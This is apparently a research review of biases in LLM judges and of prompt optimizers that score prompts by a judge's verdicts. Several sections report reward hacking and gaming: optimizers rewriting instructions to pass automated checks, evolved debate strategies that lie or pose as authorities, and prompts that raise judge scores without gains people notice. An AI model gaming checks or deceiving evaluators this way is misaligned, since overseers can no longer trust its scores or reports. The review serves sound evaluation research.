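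GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly favor a program it had written as one written by another model. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120b and about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen 3 235B had no significant self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right on 97% of tests, so its high ratio probably applies to a small error rate. Some of the ratio may reflect that a good programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. But when the researchers grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest.

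The results are easier to interpret when the requirements are more subjective. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points, and the Llama models showed no strong self-preference. In a separate instruction-following test, self-preference was clearly stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked requirements or gave scores.

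One proposed cause of a judge's preference for its own answers is that it recognizes its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, explain their choices, and then judge their own answers against another model's. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to prefer that answer correlated with its ability to recognize its own text (r = 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both the preference and the recognition.

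Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, but self-preference went up. Without that difference, the judges seem to have favored the answer they agreed with. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the explanations, so that the rival's correct choice came with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the rival's choice, even though it contradicted their own original choice.

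A competing explanation is familiarity, that judges prefer text they find more predictable. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was associated with self-recognition and output length, and less with predictability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides stronger evidence against familiarity. Telling a judge that an output was its own, or another model's, changed the score, which familiarity cannot explain because the text was the same. In another of the paper's experiments, the outputs were selections without any writing style, and self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for quality and each judge's severity.

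Every candidate prompt in a search normally uses the same task model, so if the judge gives that model's text a fixed bonus, the bonus cancels out when the search compares prompts. But the bonus may vary with the prompt. If two synonyms are enough to weaken a judge's recognition of its own text, a prompt that imposes an unusual style could lose the bonus, which would favor prompts that leave the model's usual style alone. The effect would be greatest when the task model and the judge are the same model or closely related.

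A different task model might score higher by moving toward the judge's style, particularly when the optimizer is the same model as the judge and writes its own habits into the prompt. The closest evidence is the swapped explanations, but the judge wrote those itself. Prompting another model to imitate the judge's style may have a weaker effect or none.

### Biases that nobody had listed

All of these tests start from a trait that a researcher already suspected. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. It takes pairs of answers where one is known to be better and has a large model rewrite the worse one to appeal to a known bias. It then collects the pairs that the judge now gets wrong and asks the judge to explain its mistakes in depth. The large model uses the explanations to suggest new biases that might lie behind them. If rewriting answers to appeal to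 a new bias raises the judge's error rate on a separate test set, the system adds that bias to the list and repeats the process.

The system confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and these biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. They included a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that match the source text word for word. Within one model family, the larger models had fewer biases. The counts are probably too high, because the rule for confirming a bias accepts any increase in errors, however small, and some increases will be due to chance.

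Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from such rewritten answers, on which four of five powerful models did no better than guessing. They selected the cases for difficulty, so this is not the error rate a judge would have in ordinary use. It does mean that a search could still find other biases in a judge after the four or five famous ones were removed. Their system is also a kind of optimizer, but unlike a prompt optimizer, it is designed to make the judge fail.

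### Correcting the judge

Some corrections leave the judge alone and adjust its verdicts afterward. Soumik credits Dubois and colleagues with introducing length-controlled win rates in 2024. The method uses a regression to estimate how much of a win rate comes from length. Zilinskas and colleagues describe a version for rankings, which would look like this for two prompts:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × ΔL)

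The function σ turns any number into a probability. ΔL is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations, and γ is the judge's estimated preference for length. The β terms are each prompt's strength after adjusting for length, and the search would rank prompts by them.

For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a value of 0.405 inside σ. If γ is 0.3, subtracting the effect of length leaves 0.105, which gives a corrected win rate of about 53%. Estimating γ requires the length difference to vary from question to question. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of a better prompt.

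The correction can also remove too much, since longer answers are sometimes more complete and the regression removes that difference too. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA ranking for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. Comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, so the researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

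The judge's prompt can also warn it about a bias. Results for this are mixed:

- Against invented authority, naming the bias raised accuracy by about 12 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b and by 24 points in Gemma 4, in the experiments by Yin and colleagues.
- Against length, the same kind of warning changed accuracy by about a point in either direction. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested also had instructions to ignore length, and still reacted to padding.
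- Against self-preference, a reminder did nothing for the one small judge that Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, studied. It corrected none of the cases in which Llama 3.1 8B wrongly preferred its own summary. Changing the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of them, but also overturned many verdicts where the model had been right to prefer its own.

In self-critique, the judge reviews its first verdict for signs of bias and then decides again. Yin and colleagues found that this improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. It raised Gemma 4's accuracy against extra length from 76% to 92%. It worked less well than a warning when an answer cited an invented authority. Of Claude's 106 mistakes in that test, self-critique fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62. The judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false,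 but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased.

The judge doesn't always need to know which bias to look for. This helps in a prompt search, where nobody knows in advance which trait the optimizer will find. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for any bias at all, it did about as well on most of the seven biases as when they named the right one, but clearly worse on length and invented authority. When the bias was extra length, the general request raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while naming length raised it by 4.6. Giving Claude definitions of all seven biases, without saying which one applied, raised it by 3.8 points.

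Another option is a panel of judges. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different companies by majority vote, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. A panel would help less with formatting, since four of Soumik's five judges had the same preference.

### From a biased judge to a biased search

Surface traits have the most influence when the judge is unsure. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges, so they are tempting for a search that needs thousands of verdicts. In most of the tests, the surface trait overturned 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were emotional tone and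 citations, which overturned confident verdicts too.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, found a similar contrast in seven language-model judges. They planted one error in an answer, padded that answer to about twice its length, and counted how often the judge chose the correct answer both before and after the padding. Across all 2,092 questions, most judges scored above 90% on most of these tests. On 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart. Choosing questions by the judges' errors exaggerates that gap, but the result shows that overall accuracy can hide large differences on difficult questions. As a search closes in on its best prompts, more of its comparisons are likely to be difficult.

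None of these experiments includes a prompt search. The researchers had a model pad answers or add headings while changing as little else as possible. In a search, an instruction that has this effect also has to beat others that improve the content. The trait it adds, such as length or formatting, must also have room to increase. A search can exploit Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong preference for markdown if the seed prompt produces plain paragraphs. If the task model already puts headings and bullets in every answer, as many do by default, the same preference favors no candidate over another.

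## Prompts chosen by a judge and tested on known answers

Researchers can test directly whether a biased judge misleads a prompt search by using tasks with known answers. The optimizer uses only the judge's verdicts, and the researchers then count how many new questions the model answers correctly with the winning prompt. Accuracy rose in most of these experiments.

### Duels between prompts

Wu and colleagues ran the widest of these tests on their Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO). A duel compares two prompts on one question. Comparing every prompt with every other on every question would take too many duels, so PDO concentrates on pairs whose outcome is still uncertain. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution for prompt A's win rate against prompt B, Beta(wins + 1, losses + 1), which narrows as results come in. After three wins and one loss, the distribution is wide, with a mean of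 0.67. After 30 wins and 10 losses, it is much narrower, with a mean of 0.74.

Each round starts with a random draw from these distributions. PDO picks the prompt that beats the most rivals in the draw, leaving out any that have clearly fallen behind. A second draw then picks an opponent from the prompts that the first pick has not yet clearly beaten. A prompt with few results has wide distributions, so it sometimes draws high win rates and gets picked. Statisticians call this method double Thompson sampling.

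The search began with 20 prompts that a model had written from unlabeled examples, and ran for 30 rounds of 25 duels each. After rounds 10 and 20, PDO replaced the ten lowest-ranked prompts with rewrites of the top three. At the end it returned the prompt that beat the most others.

Wu and colleagues used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that are hard for language models. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the duels. The search used half the questions and the test used the other half. Results were averaged over ten runs. Compared with SPO, two standard handwritten prompts and no prompt, PDO's prompt had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. The table shows six of the tasks. Its last column gives the accuracy when the winner was chosen from the same candidates using labeled questions instead of the judge.

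| Task | No prompt | SPO | PDO, judge picks | PDO, labels pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 76.6% | 81.8% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Tracking five swapped objects | 69.5% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Navigate | 86.9% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Salient (errors in translations) | 69.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 73.9% | 72.1% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
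| Geometric | 43.4% | 65.0% | 59.8% | 71.2% |

PDO's 13 wins varied in size. On Web of Lies and on tracking five or seven objects, it led the next best method by 7 to 10 points. On at least five other tasks, it led by a point or less, while results varied by about three points between runs. On Salient and the seven-object deduction task, the prompt the judge chose did slightly worse than no prompt.

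SPO did worse than no prompt on at least eight of the 16 tasks, mostly by less than two points. Since it keeps only one prompt at a time, one wrong verdict can make it discard a good prompt for the rest of the run. A rival team ran this comparison, but it still shows that a judge can approve a series of rewrites that leave accuracy unchanged or lower.

PDO did better by rewriting prompts than by only picking the best of its first 20. When Wu and colleagues turned off rewriting, the final prompt was significantly less accurate on eight tasks, by about six points on Geometric and Web of Lies, and significantly more accurate on none.

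### When the judge cannot tell which answer is right

The Geometric task is to identify the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. The prompt chosen by the judge scored 16 points higher than no prompt, but 11.4 points lower than the prompt chosen using labels. On the other tasks, the gap between the two chosen prompts was about five points or less, and on three of them the judge's prompt did very slightly better.

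To find out how much of this was due to the judge, Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts and ran duels judged either by Llama or by an artificial judge that always chose the more accurate prompt. With the artificial judge, the best prompt was in the lead by round 4. With Llama, the leading prompt climbed to about second place in accuracy on tracking seven objects and between second and third on Web of Lies, but stayed between sixth and eighth on Geometric.

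They also measured how often each judge chose the correct answer when two prompts gave different ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Geometric | Tracking seven objects | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 98% | 99% |

A judge that is right 59% of the time still points in the right direction, but only faintly. Suppose two prompts disagree on a set of questions, and prompt A is right on a share s of them. If the judge finds the right answer with probability a, then:

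A's win rate = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(s − 1/2)

If A is right on two thirds of these questions, a perfect judge gives it 67% of the duels. A judge with a = 0.89 gives it 63%, and one with a = 0.59 gives it 53%. It takes about 60 duels to tell a 63% win rate from an even split with reasonable confidence, and about 1,100 for a 53% win rate. A whole PDO run has 750 duels for all its prompts together. Noise could therefore explain the failure on Geometric without any bias toward a style. If the judge also favored certain wrong answers, more duels would not correct that bias.

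When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Llama as the judge, PDO's prompts on Geometric beat SPO's at every judging budget that Wu and colleagues tried. Switching judges also helped on a causal reasoning task where Llama had been unreliable.

But a strong judge does not always close the gap. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) used GPT-5 as both judge and optimizer in *PrefPO*, with GPT-4o as the task model. The judge compares the answers from two prompts and explains its choice, and the optimizer uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. They ran the search on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, once with the correct answers shown to the judge and once without.

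The two versions scored close together on six tasks. On Geometric, the search without answers reached 80.7% and the search with answers 91.5%, a gap almost as large as PDO's. The gaps were also wide on movie recommendations (77.4% against 85.9%) and on Disambiguation, which asks what an unclear pronoun refers to (67.7% against 81.8%). GPT-5 gets only 72% of the Disambiguation questions right when it answers them itself. Giving the judge more unlabeled questions did not improve the result, and Singhal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's inability to pick the better output.

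The judge's own ability doesn't fully predict whether the answers help, since GPT-5 also scores only 71% on causal judgment, where they made no difference. In both versions, the final prompt seems to have been chosen using labeled validation questions. In the version without answers, the judge therefore only guided the rewriting, which makes this an easier test than PDO's.

These experiments suit a judge better than most real uses would. A judge choosing between two different answers to a multiple-choice question is solving the problem with all but two options removed, and a judge that can do that is almost as good as an answer key. Essays are harder to compare because two of them can differ in many ways at once, and no single difference determines which is better.

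### When both answers are right

In many duels, both prompts answer correctly. Two prompts that are each 90% accurate must both be right on at least 80% of the questions, so most duels on easy tasks are like this. PDO then has the judge compare the written reasoning for coherence, completeness, clarity and accuracy, which is when a preference for a certain style is most likely to affect the result.

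For each task, Wu and colleagues took a more accurate prompt and a less accurate one and had the judge compare their reasoning only on questions that both got right. The judge showed a moderate tendency to prefer the more accurate prompt's reasoning. This tendency was consistent on Web of Lies and on tracking objects, where PDO did well, and unreliable on Geometric and Salient, where PDO did badly. In one Web of Lies example, the judge chose the better prompt's reasoning because it was more concise, so the judge did not always prefer longer reasoning.

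The quality of the reasoning seems to carry some information about the prompt, but less than a disagreement over the answer does. Wu and colleagues tried giving verdicts on reasoning less weight, crediting the winner with 0.7 of a win and the loser with 0.3. On the tasks where these verdicts were noisier, the search then usually found good prompts sooner. They acknowledge that PDO optimizes for the judge's idea of quality and may favor stylistic patterns that the judge prefers.

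### SPO and UPA on five benchmarks

Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam mathematics (AGIEval-MATH), statements to classify as true or false (LIAR), sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (WSC) and the navigation puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts. SPO averaged 66.9, compared with 61.6 for no prompt and 65.0 for the best handwritten prompt. OPRO, an optimizer that uses labels to score each prompt and shows those scores to the model writing the next one, averaged 66.6. SPO cost $0.15 per benchmark and OPRO cost $4.51.

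SPO's lead of 0.3 points over OPRO means little, but matching OPRO is a good result for a method that uses three unlabeled questions per round. The result also depends on the models used. SPO's average fell to 66.3 when GPT-4o wrote the prompts.

*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the same judge and task model but searched more widely. Its method, Unsupervised Prompt Agent, builds a tree of prompts in which each new prompt is a revision of its parent. The judge compares parent and child on five questions, in both orders, and gives one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. After 100 revisions, the system picks five finalists and holds a round-robin tournament on ten questions. It then estimates each finalist's strength from all the results together, so a win against a strong rival counts for more.

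They also ran the finished prompts on newer models without optimizing them again. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for both SPO and UPA. The table shows average scores over the five benchmarks.

| Prompt | Uses labels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 61.6 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 82.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | no | 63.8 | 90.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
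| OPRO | yes | 66.6 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 86.3 |
| SPO | no | 66.3 | 90.4 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| PDO | no | 67.5 | 90.7 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| UPA | no | 69.3 | 91.4 | 87.0 | 86.7 |

UPA came first with every model. The small margins in the GPT-4o-mini column deserve some caution, because Peng and colleagues describe their own scores as accuracy but copied most of the baselines from Xiang and colleagues, who measured three of the benchmarks with F1.

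The gains are much smaller on the newer models. UPA's prompts added 7.7 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 1.4 for GPT-5 and 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On DeepSeek, "Let's think step by step" did better than the prompts from SPO and PDO. Much of what these searches find is probably advice to work carefully through the problem, which newer models tend to do anyway.

Replacing the judge made almost no difference here. When GPT-4o wrote the prompts, the average was 69.3 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 69.4 with GPT-4o and 69.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the model that wrote the prompts mattered more, since using GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o lowered the average to 66.5.

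Another of Peng and colleagues' experiments suggests that the judge does matter, and that this result can't be explained by most rewrites being improvements. When they skipped the tournament and returned the prompt with the highest win rate against its parent, the average fell to 64.7, less than a point above the starting prompt. A win rate from five questions is mostly luck. The judge's verdicts were useful once the system combined enough of them, and on these benchmarks a cheap judge was good enough.

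Xiang and colleagues also tried different judges on the navigation puzzles. With Claude 3 Haiku answering the questions, the search reached 68.2 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge and 82.0 when the judge was Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o-mini. The strongest judge gave the worst result, but this may well be chance because each round used so few questions.

### What an answer key misses

In a verdict that Peng and colleagues call representative, the judge compares two answers to a question about the order of stability of seven carbocations, which are positively charged molecules. One answer works out an order that matches none of the options and picks the closest. The other also finds no match, says the options may contain an error, and still picks one. The judge prefers the first because it is more structured and reaches a clear conclusion. The judge's explanation does not address which order is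 chemically correct.

The same search produced a prompt for LIAR that tells the task model to gather evidence from official documents, statistics and expert analyses, and to cite them. The task model received only the prompt and the question, so it could not look anything up. Accuracy was 68.2% with this prompt and 63.5% with no prompt. The instruction may have helped by making the model consider the evidence for each statement. It may also have led the model to invent sources, which some judges reward. Accuracy doesn't show whether either happened, because it measures only how many true-or-false labels are correct.

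Accuracy can also rise or fall without any change in the model's reasoning. In tests by Singhal and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 9% on counting objects without an optimized prompt because of how it formatted its answers. A prompt that fixes the format can therefore raise accuracy by a large amount without improving the model's counting.

They also found that optimizers gamed automated checks. A program tested whether answers complied with 148 instructions such as "write at least 50 sentences". To pass more reliably, TextGrad, an optimizer that revises prompts using a model's written criticism, changed "at least 50" to "exactly 65". Another model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for such tricks and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimized instructions, so the true rates are probably lower.

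### Checking open-ended answers against a reference

Wu and colleagues also ran PDO on MS MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into Bing, with answers written by people. During the prompt search, the judge read the question, a source passage and two answers, and picked the better answer. For the final test, Llama scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the human one. PDO scored higher than SPO on all four types of question.

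Llama was the judge in both the search and the final test, so the result might only reflect Llama's preferences. As a check, other models rescored the saved answers that ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts had produced for one type of question. PDO led with every judge, by 0.18 points with Llama, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.12 with Mistral Large and 0.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable of the five.

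They also asked ten graduate students to compare answers from PDO and SPO on 20 questions, without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. The sample was small, and the researchers chose only questions where Llama had scored the two answers differently.

Both checks compare PDO with SPO, which also uses a judge to choose prompts. If both methods had pushed answers toward the same trait that the judge favors, neither check would reveal it. Also rescoring answers from an unoptimized prompt would have been more informative.

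Peng and colleagues had no reference answers for their open-ended tests on writing, roleplay and humanities questions, so a model judged the responses. Responses written with UPA's prompts won 55 to 85% of comparisons against responses written without a prompt, depending on the task and model. The prompt UPA selected for writing includes a request for "creativity and emotional engagement" and vivid language. In one published sample, the user asks for a short email requesting feedback on a report. GPT-5 writes about 70 words without a prompt and about 110 with UPA's prompt.

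### Debates in front of a judge

Another way to help a judge is to have a model argue about the answers first. In DEEVO, an optimizer from Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Tournament of Prompts*, a model debates the strengths and weaknesses of two answers over several rounds before it declares a winner. Each prompt has an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, which predicts that A beats B with probability:

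1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point Elo lead means a 64% chance of winning. Nair and colleagues report that DEEVO beat handwritten prompts and other optimizers on tasks with known answers, without using those answers to choose its prompts.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) optimizes prompts that give a model a debating strategy. In its system, DebateQD, two copies of a model read a story or article and argue for different answers to a question about it, one correct and one wrong. The judge reads only the debate and decides which answer is correct. The optimization starts from 35 short prompts, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You lie", grouped into seven families that include rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception.

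In the persuasion version, a strategy's rating rises when it convinces the judge, whether or not its side is correct. Each strategy argues both sides, so it gains nothing from being assigned the easier answer. In the truth version, the system rates pairs of strategies by how often the judge reaches the correct answer after hearing both. In each of 20 generations, the system discards the worse half of every family and has a model write new strategies based on the survivors. The researchers ran the experiment at three model sizes, using Qwen 2.5 models of the same size for every role.

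More persuasive strategies also led the judge to more correct answers. In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's persuasion rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.892. This correlation is probably inflated because one of the seven families kept its worst strategies on purpose, which widened the range of both measures.

Reedi and colleagues compared how much accuracy dropped between the questions used in the search and new ones. The persuasion version had the smaller drop in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest difference, nearly 14 points, came from a search with three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion was better by 0.6 and 3.2 points for two model sizes and worse by 1.6 for the third. The persuasion search never used the correct answers, so it could not overfit to them, and part of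 this advantage was to be expected. The more useful finding is that the persuasion version still often matched or beat the truth version on new questions.

In an example run with 100 questions, the rationality family of evolved strategies led for most of the search, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. The evolved deceptive strategies told the debater to pose as the leading authority and stress that experts overwhelmingly agree. This resembles the invented authority that misled judges in tests without a search.

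The strategies also grew longer. In one run, the rationality prompts went from about 10 words to more than 200, although the model writing them had instructions to stay under 200. Reedi and colleagues suggest that longer prompts give more useful instructions, and that the judge's preference for length may have contributed. But each argument was limited to 150 words, which left little room for that preference to matter. After 15 generations, "You try to manipulate", a four-word strategy from the original set, was still competitive with paragraph-long deceptive strategies.

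These results measure the judge's accuracy after it has heard both sides. Each strategy debated a copy of itself, so both the correct and incorrect sides could use any trick that impressed the judge, and its effects could largely cancel out. A task prompt for an ordinary assistant produces one answer with nobody arguing against it. A deceptive strategy that does no harm in a balanced debate could mislead a reader who sees only that answer, and DebateQD did not test that case.

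## Outputs rated by the judge and by people

An email or an essay has no known correct answer, so the natural way to check whether it got better is to ask people. Few studies of prompt optimization do this for text. The most direct example is *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which a judge and a group of people rated answers from the same model.

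Alazraki and colleagues trained a small language model to write task prompts that would raise a judge's scores. For each question, this prompt writer produced a new task prompt, and a task model answered the question under it. The judge, Cohere's large model Command R+, then rated the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt writer learned only from these ratings. They describe the method as an attack on the judge, but its goal, a higher judge score, is the same as in an ordinary judge-driven search.

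The test was MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions spread evenly over eight subjects: writing, role-play, reasoning, math, coding, extracting information, science and the humanities.

### Four judges and a group of people

The main comparison used Command R7B, a small Cohere model, as the task model. Command R+ rated R7B's answers with and without the optimized prompts, and so did three judges that had played no part in the training, all from other companies. Machine learning experts also rated the answers for correctness and quality on the same 1–10 scale, without knowing which came from optimized prompts.

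| Rater | Without optimized prompts | With optimized prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | +0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | +0.31 |
| Human experts | 6.22 | 6.24 | +0.02 |

All four judges scored the answers from the optimized prompts higher, but people rated them about the same. People gave a "Good" rating in 118 of 240 ratings without the optimized prompts and 113 with them, and "Poor" ratings went from 72 to 73.

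If human ratings are taken as the measure of task quality, the judge's scores exceeded quality by 1.07 points before optimization and by 1.69 points after it. Nearly all of the 0.64-point rise in the judge's scores came without a matching rise in human ratings.

The other three judges would have misled anyone who used them as the independent check, because their scores showed between half and three quarters of the original gain, which looks like good confirmation. The result was less uniform on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, which is scored from 0 to 100. The prompts raised Command R7B's score by 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge but by only 1.2 with GPT-4, a gain within the variation between runs.

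Human ratings are noisy too. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.78), so careless rating probably doesn't explain the lack of a difference. But if individual ratings vary by about three points, which is a guess based on how many answers were rated "Poor" and "Good", the difference between two averages of 240 ratings is uncertain by roughly half a point. The experts could have missed a real gain of 0.2 or 0.3, but probably not one as large as the gain in the judge's ratings.

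### Where the extra points came from

Math, coding and reasoning account for about 95% of the overall gain in the judge's scores. Command R7B's score rose from 3.43 to 6.51 in math, from 6.33 to 7.49 in coding and from 5.25 to 5.89 in reasoning. The other five subjects changed by less than 0.2 points each, and four of them had started above 8.5.

Math and reasoning questions have correct answers, so Alazraki and colleagues could count how many the models got right. Across all three task models, 45.9% of final answers were correct without the optimized prompts and 44.2% with them. With 40 such questions per model, the difference is about two answers in 120, too small to mean anything. The judge's average score for the same subjects and models rose from 5.57 to 6.71. The judge was given the correct answers when it scored these responses.

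One published example asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. Without an optimized prompt, Command R7B sets up a standard formula, makes a mistake and answers 7. With an optimized prompt, its answer is much easier to read but further from correct. It names the corners, states the formula and substitutes the numbers under separate bold headings, then answers 10 under the heading "Conclusion".

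The new answers usually broke the reasoning into separate paragraphs with explanatory headings, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this layout alone may explain the higher scores. They did not test this, but it fits the preference for markdown that Soumik measured in four of five judges. A simple test would be to strip the headings from the new answers and have the judge score them again. This would also help to separate the effect of layout from that of partial credit, which the judge might have been giving for visible working, as a math teacher would.

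This does not necessarily conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that formatting rarely led a judge to prefer a wrong answer over a right one, because their judges compared the two answers side by side. Here the judge saw one answer at a time, and for more than half of the math and reasoning questions that answer was wrong. A judge that would never pick a tidy wrong answer over a correct one may still give it a 6 and an untidy wrong answer a 3.

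Length does not seem to explain the higher scores. Alazraki and colleagues also tried several cruder ways of raising scores by editing finished answers. Asking the model to make its answer longer left the Command R+ score almost unchanged (7.31) and lowered the GPT-4o-mini score from 6.40 to 5.61. Adding an invented book citation raised the Command R+ score to 7.40 but lowered the scores from the other three judges. The trained prompt writer got higher scores than these edits from every judge, although nobody told it which biases to look for.

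The judge's score gains were concentrated in math, coding and reasoning, which also limits what the human ratings can show about other kinds of work. The judge's scores for writing and role-play hardly changed, so there was little gain for people to confirm or reject. The study shows a judge giving too much credit for presentation on problems with right answers, but it's unknown whether the same happens with advice or reports, where presentation is part of the job.

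### What the winning prompts looked like

The prompts written for the two Cohere task models mostly read like study advice. One question asks for a short email seeking a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. The prompt for the larger model lays out a greeting, an introduction, a request and a polite closing. The prompt for Command R7B is several paragraphs long. It recommends reading the supervisor's publications and checking whether the supervisor has a financial conflict of interest, neither of which helps much with a short email.

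The third task model was Llama 3.1 70B, and a smaller Llama model wrote its prompts. For the same email, the prompt repeats one broken phrase about "a specific example" over and over. The judge's average score for Llama's answers still rose slightly, from 8.06 to 8.22 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.02 to 0.59).

Ordinary prompt optimization looks for one prompt that works on every input, so it matters whether the effect depends on writing a new prompt for each question. Alazraki and colleagues tested this by hiding the question from the prompt writer. In a further version, they also gave the prompt writer no instructions.

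| Task model | No optimized prompt | Prompt written for the question | Question hidden | No question or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.76 | 7.70 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 8.14 | 8.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 8.19 | 8.18 |

Most of the gain remained when the question was hidden. The prompts for the Cohere models then gave general exam advice, telling the model to read the question carefully, work step by step, show its reasoning, and organize the answer well. A person or an optimizer such as GEPA or SPO could easily write the same thing. People did not rate these answers, so only the judge's ratings are available for general prompts.

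The prompts behind the last column are stranger. One explains that the "v" in "v1" stands for "version", and another lists verbs that people confuse, such as "lie" and "lay". The Llama prompts were meaningless strings of letters. Random strings of the same length did not raise scores, so the training had found something in these texts that affects the task model, even if no reader could say what. A person who reviewed the prompts before deployment would probably reject the gibberish and approve the exam advice, and could not tell from its wording that the advice had failed to improve the answers.

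The prompts also carried over between task models. Command R7B scored 7.68 with prompts from the writer trained on Command R, and 7.40 with those from the Llama writer. Llama did about as well with prompts from either Cohere writer as with its own.

### How much the result applies to ordinary searches

Reinforcement learning changed the prompt writer's weights over many thousands of questions, using up to 128,000 ratings from the judge. An evolutionary search with a few hundred verdicts applies far less optimization pressure and might stop before it finds whatever the trained writer found. But the advice to show each step under clear headings is not hard to find, and a language model asked to improve a prompt may suggest it in the first round.

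The gain shrank as the task models got stronger, from 0.64 for Command R7B to 0.35 for Command R and 0.16 for Llama. This might be because stronger models leave less to exploit. It might also be because the researchers tuned their training settings only on Command R7B, and because Llama's score started above 8.

All of these models are now old, which matters most for the judges. A judge from late 2026 can solve most MT-Bench math problems, so it would be less likely to give a high score to an answer that gets a triangle's area wrong. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested also penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 rewarded. The study is good evidence that a judge's score can rise by more than half a point with no benefit that people notice. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with human raters on current models, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens today.

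### Essays revised under a judge's comments

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar split between judge and people in a simpler setting. They started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. A judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, an author model rewrote the essay in response, and the cycle ran five times. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both judge and author.

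Three people then scored each version, using the same rubric as the judge. The raters were native English speakers who either had a humanities degree or taught humanities, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and leveled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two agreed only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores rose for about one round, then stayed flat or fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were also rising by the end.

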